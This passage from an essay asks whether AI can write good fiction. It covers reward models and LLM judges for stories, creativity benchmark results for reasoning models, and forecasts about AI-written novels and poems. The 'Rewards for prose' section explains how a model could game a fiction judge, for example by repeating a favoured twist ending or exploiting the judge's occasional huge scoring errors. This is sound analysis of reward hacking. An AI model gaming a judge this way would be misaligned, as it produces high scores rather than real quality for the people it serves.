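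Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes what may be a better candidate. In late November, OpenAI and Anthropic released separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient computation, and OpenAI added nine more papers the next day. Several of the results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. If mathematicians find that the models invented this framework rather than just applying it, the case for transformation would be fairly strong. The journalists who reported the results had found no public review by independent experts.

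The colleague whom Häggström described would still object that no AI has come up with a question as important as Riemann's. Infobae reports, however, that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of the October problems itself, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this. Even if they are right, a model that poses questions because an evaluation calls for them isn't pursuing a purpose of its own.

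Lean also does not measure whether a question was worth asking. The Live Science opinion article *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that AI could produce hundreds of thousands of correct variations on a theorem that lead nowhere, and that mathematicians will have to judge which results matter. Mathematicians can reliably check that a result is correct before they make that judgement, but fiction has almost no equivalent check.

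### Rewards for prose

A program can check that a story is under a thousand words, that a couplet rhymes, or that the word "letter" appears, but not whether readers will grow fond of a character. Developers who want to use reinforcement learning for fiction therefore need a substitute for such a program, usually a reward model or a language model that grades each story against a written rubric.

The judge model in the benchmark by He and colleagues followed a rubric that gave credit for qualities such as unexpected plot twists and striking imagery. If a developer used its scores as rewards, a model might learn that the judge gives high scores to an ending in which the policeman turns out to be the widow's son. The model would then write that ending every time, and every copy would score well for surprise because the judge scores each story separately.

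Even an unbiased judge can mislead if it is imprecise. Suppose its score is true quality plus an error, with both normally distributed and equally variable. If a developer generates 1,000 stories and keeps the one with the highest score, its quality will on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 under a perfect judge. About half of the winner's apparent lead is error, but the story is still very good, so an imprecise judge can be useful. A judge that occasionally makes huge errors is more dangerous, for example one that gives full marks to any story ending with rain on a windowpane. The harder a model searches for high scores, the more likely it is to find such an error. A bug in Lean would cause the same problem, but mathematicians can check a proof with several independent kernels, and literary quality has no equivalent check.

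A reward model is limited by the judgment of the people who rate the answers. In the fine-tuning experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers hardly agreed with each other about the quality of prompted passages, while expert writers agreed moderately. A reward model trained on the general readers' votes would learn little except whatever mild tastes they share. Hiring experts would help, but averaging their ratings would penalize stories that divide them. A story that every rater gives 6 out of 10 scores higher than one that half of them give 10 and the other half give 1, which averages 5.5. Plenty of good fiction divides readers this way, and a training method built on averages would steer models away from it.

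In 2025, Alexander Gurung and Mirella Lapata tried a reward that needs no judge. They had a model read a summary of a novel so far and reason its way to a plan for the next chapter. The reward depended on how much the plan helped a language model predict the author's actual chapter. If the plan reads "she destroys the letter before the policeman sits down" and the real chapter goes that way, the chapter's words become easier to predict and the plan earns a reward. People preferred the resulting chapters to those from untrained and fine-tuned models on almost every measure.

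This method trains planning directly, with a signal that comes from next-token prediction. But a plan for a different and better chapter gets no reward, so the model learns to plan as published authors do. That would already be a large improvement for most people who want a story.

### Whether longer reasoning makes models more creative

The benchmark by He and colleagues includes two 32-billion-parameter models from the same developer. Qwen2.5 32B answers directly, while QwQ-32B was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The table gives their creativity scores out of 100.

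| Task | Qwen2.5 32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 29.7 | 37.3 |
| Programs | 37.5 | 56.4 |
| Stories | 48.8 | 77.9 |
| Practical ideas | 25.7 | 45.5 |

QwQ's overall score was 18.9 points higher, while going from 7 to 72 billion parameters within the Qwen2.5 family had added only 3.4. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also scored higher on every measure with its reasoning mode on than with it off. This is a cleaner comparison because the model was the same.

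The story scores again depend on a language model's judgement, and the models had instructions to avoid clichés, keep the plot coherent, and include one unexpected turn that feels earned in hindsight. A model that reasons first can check that it has met each requirement, which a judge with similar criteria will reward. But Gemma 3 27B, which doesn't reason first, scored 75.2 for stories, nearly as high as QwQ. Reasoning may therefore be one of several ways to get a high score on this test.

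Wang and colleagues found that reasoning had a more uneven effect in programming. It clearly helped models solve problems without the usual method, but it was almost no help in merging methods from different areas. They suggest that merging methods depends more on retrieving the right knowledge than on long chains of thought. A ban on the usual method also gives the model something definite to check its work against. If fiction follows the same pattern, longer reasoning would help more with keeping the widow's story consistent than with inventing the eaten letter. But code is very different from fiction, so the analogy is weak evidence.

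### What forecasters expect

Recent forecasts greatly underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million reward, would be solved by the end of 2026. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. These errors are a reason to doubt confident claims that machines are decades away from writing good novels, but not to expect literature to advance as quickly as mathematics, since progress was fastest where a program could check the work.

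In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI could write a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list. Their combined answers gave an even chance by 2049. For a song good enough to reach the American Top 40, the even-chance date was about eleven years after the survey. The group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers included a different question, about when AI could produce a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. The researchers gave that at least an even chance by 2028.

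The answers to the two song questions don't form a trend, because the Top 40 question is about popularity and the Taylor Swift question is about imitation, which next-token training is well suited to. The survey questions also allow any method, whatever its training objective or scale, so a machine-written bestseller in 2030 would settle the forecast without showing that more pretraining had produced it. Sales alone wouldn't show that the book was good either, since a famous name on the cover, heavy human editing or the novelty of a robot author could each sell a mediocre book. The best evidence would be a novel that reached the list before buyers knew a model had written it, with the prompts and edits published afterwards.

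Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that even GPT-6 or GPT-7 might manage only the equivalent of a real poet's okay poem. His forecast is about generations of a product, so it covers everything that goes into the models, including reinforcement learning. It is modest for someone who sells the models, though a real poet's okay poem would be above the amateur level where Cropley put his ceiling. Now that GPT-6 Astra has been released, people could test the GPT-6 half of the forecast by having experienced readers, without knowing the source, compare its poems with both the typical and the best work of established poets. Everyone involved would have to agree beforehand how many drafts the model could write and who would choose among them.

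Yann LeCun expects less from scaling than either of these forecasts predicts. Since 2022 he has argued for systems that predict an abstract description of what happens next instead of the exact words or pixels, and that plan their actions to reduce a built-in cost function. In the widow example, such a system would predict that she will get rid of the evidence, without having to divide probability among "ate", "burned" and "hid". LeCun assumes that the objective and architecture of language models are at fault, and that more compute won't make up for them. His claim is about human-level intelligence in general, so a proof or a fine novel from a language model wouldn't refute it by itself.

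LeCun's proposal most directly addresses the governing plan. The designer chooses the built-in cost function, so it wouldn't count as the system's own purpose. To test whether the proposal improves planning, researchers could train language models and systems of LeCun's design on the same novels with the same compute, then have readers judge whether the endings of the resulting stories follow from their beginnings. If language models kept pace as both kinds of system grew, it would be hard to keep blaming the next-token objective for bad plots.
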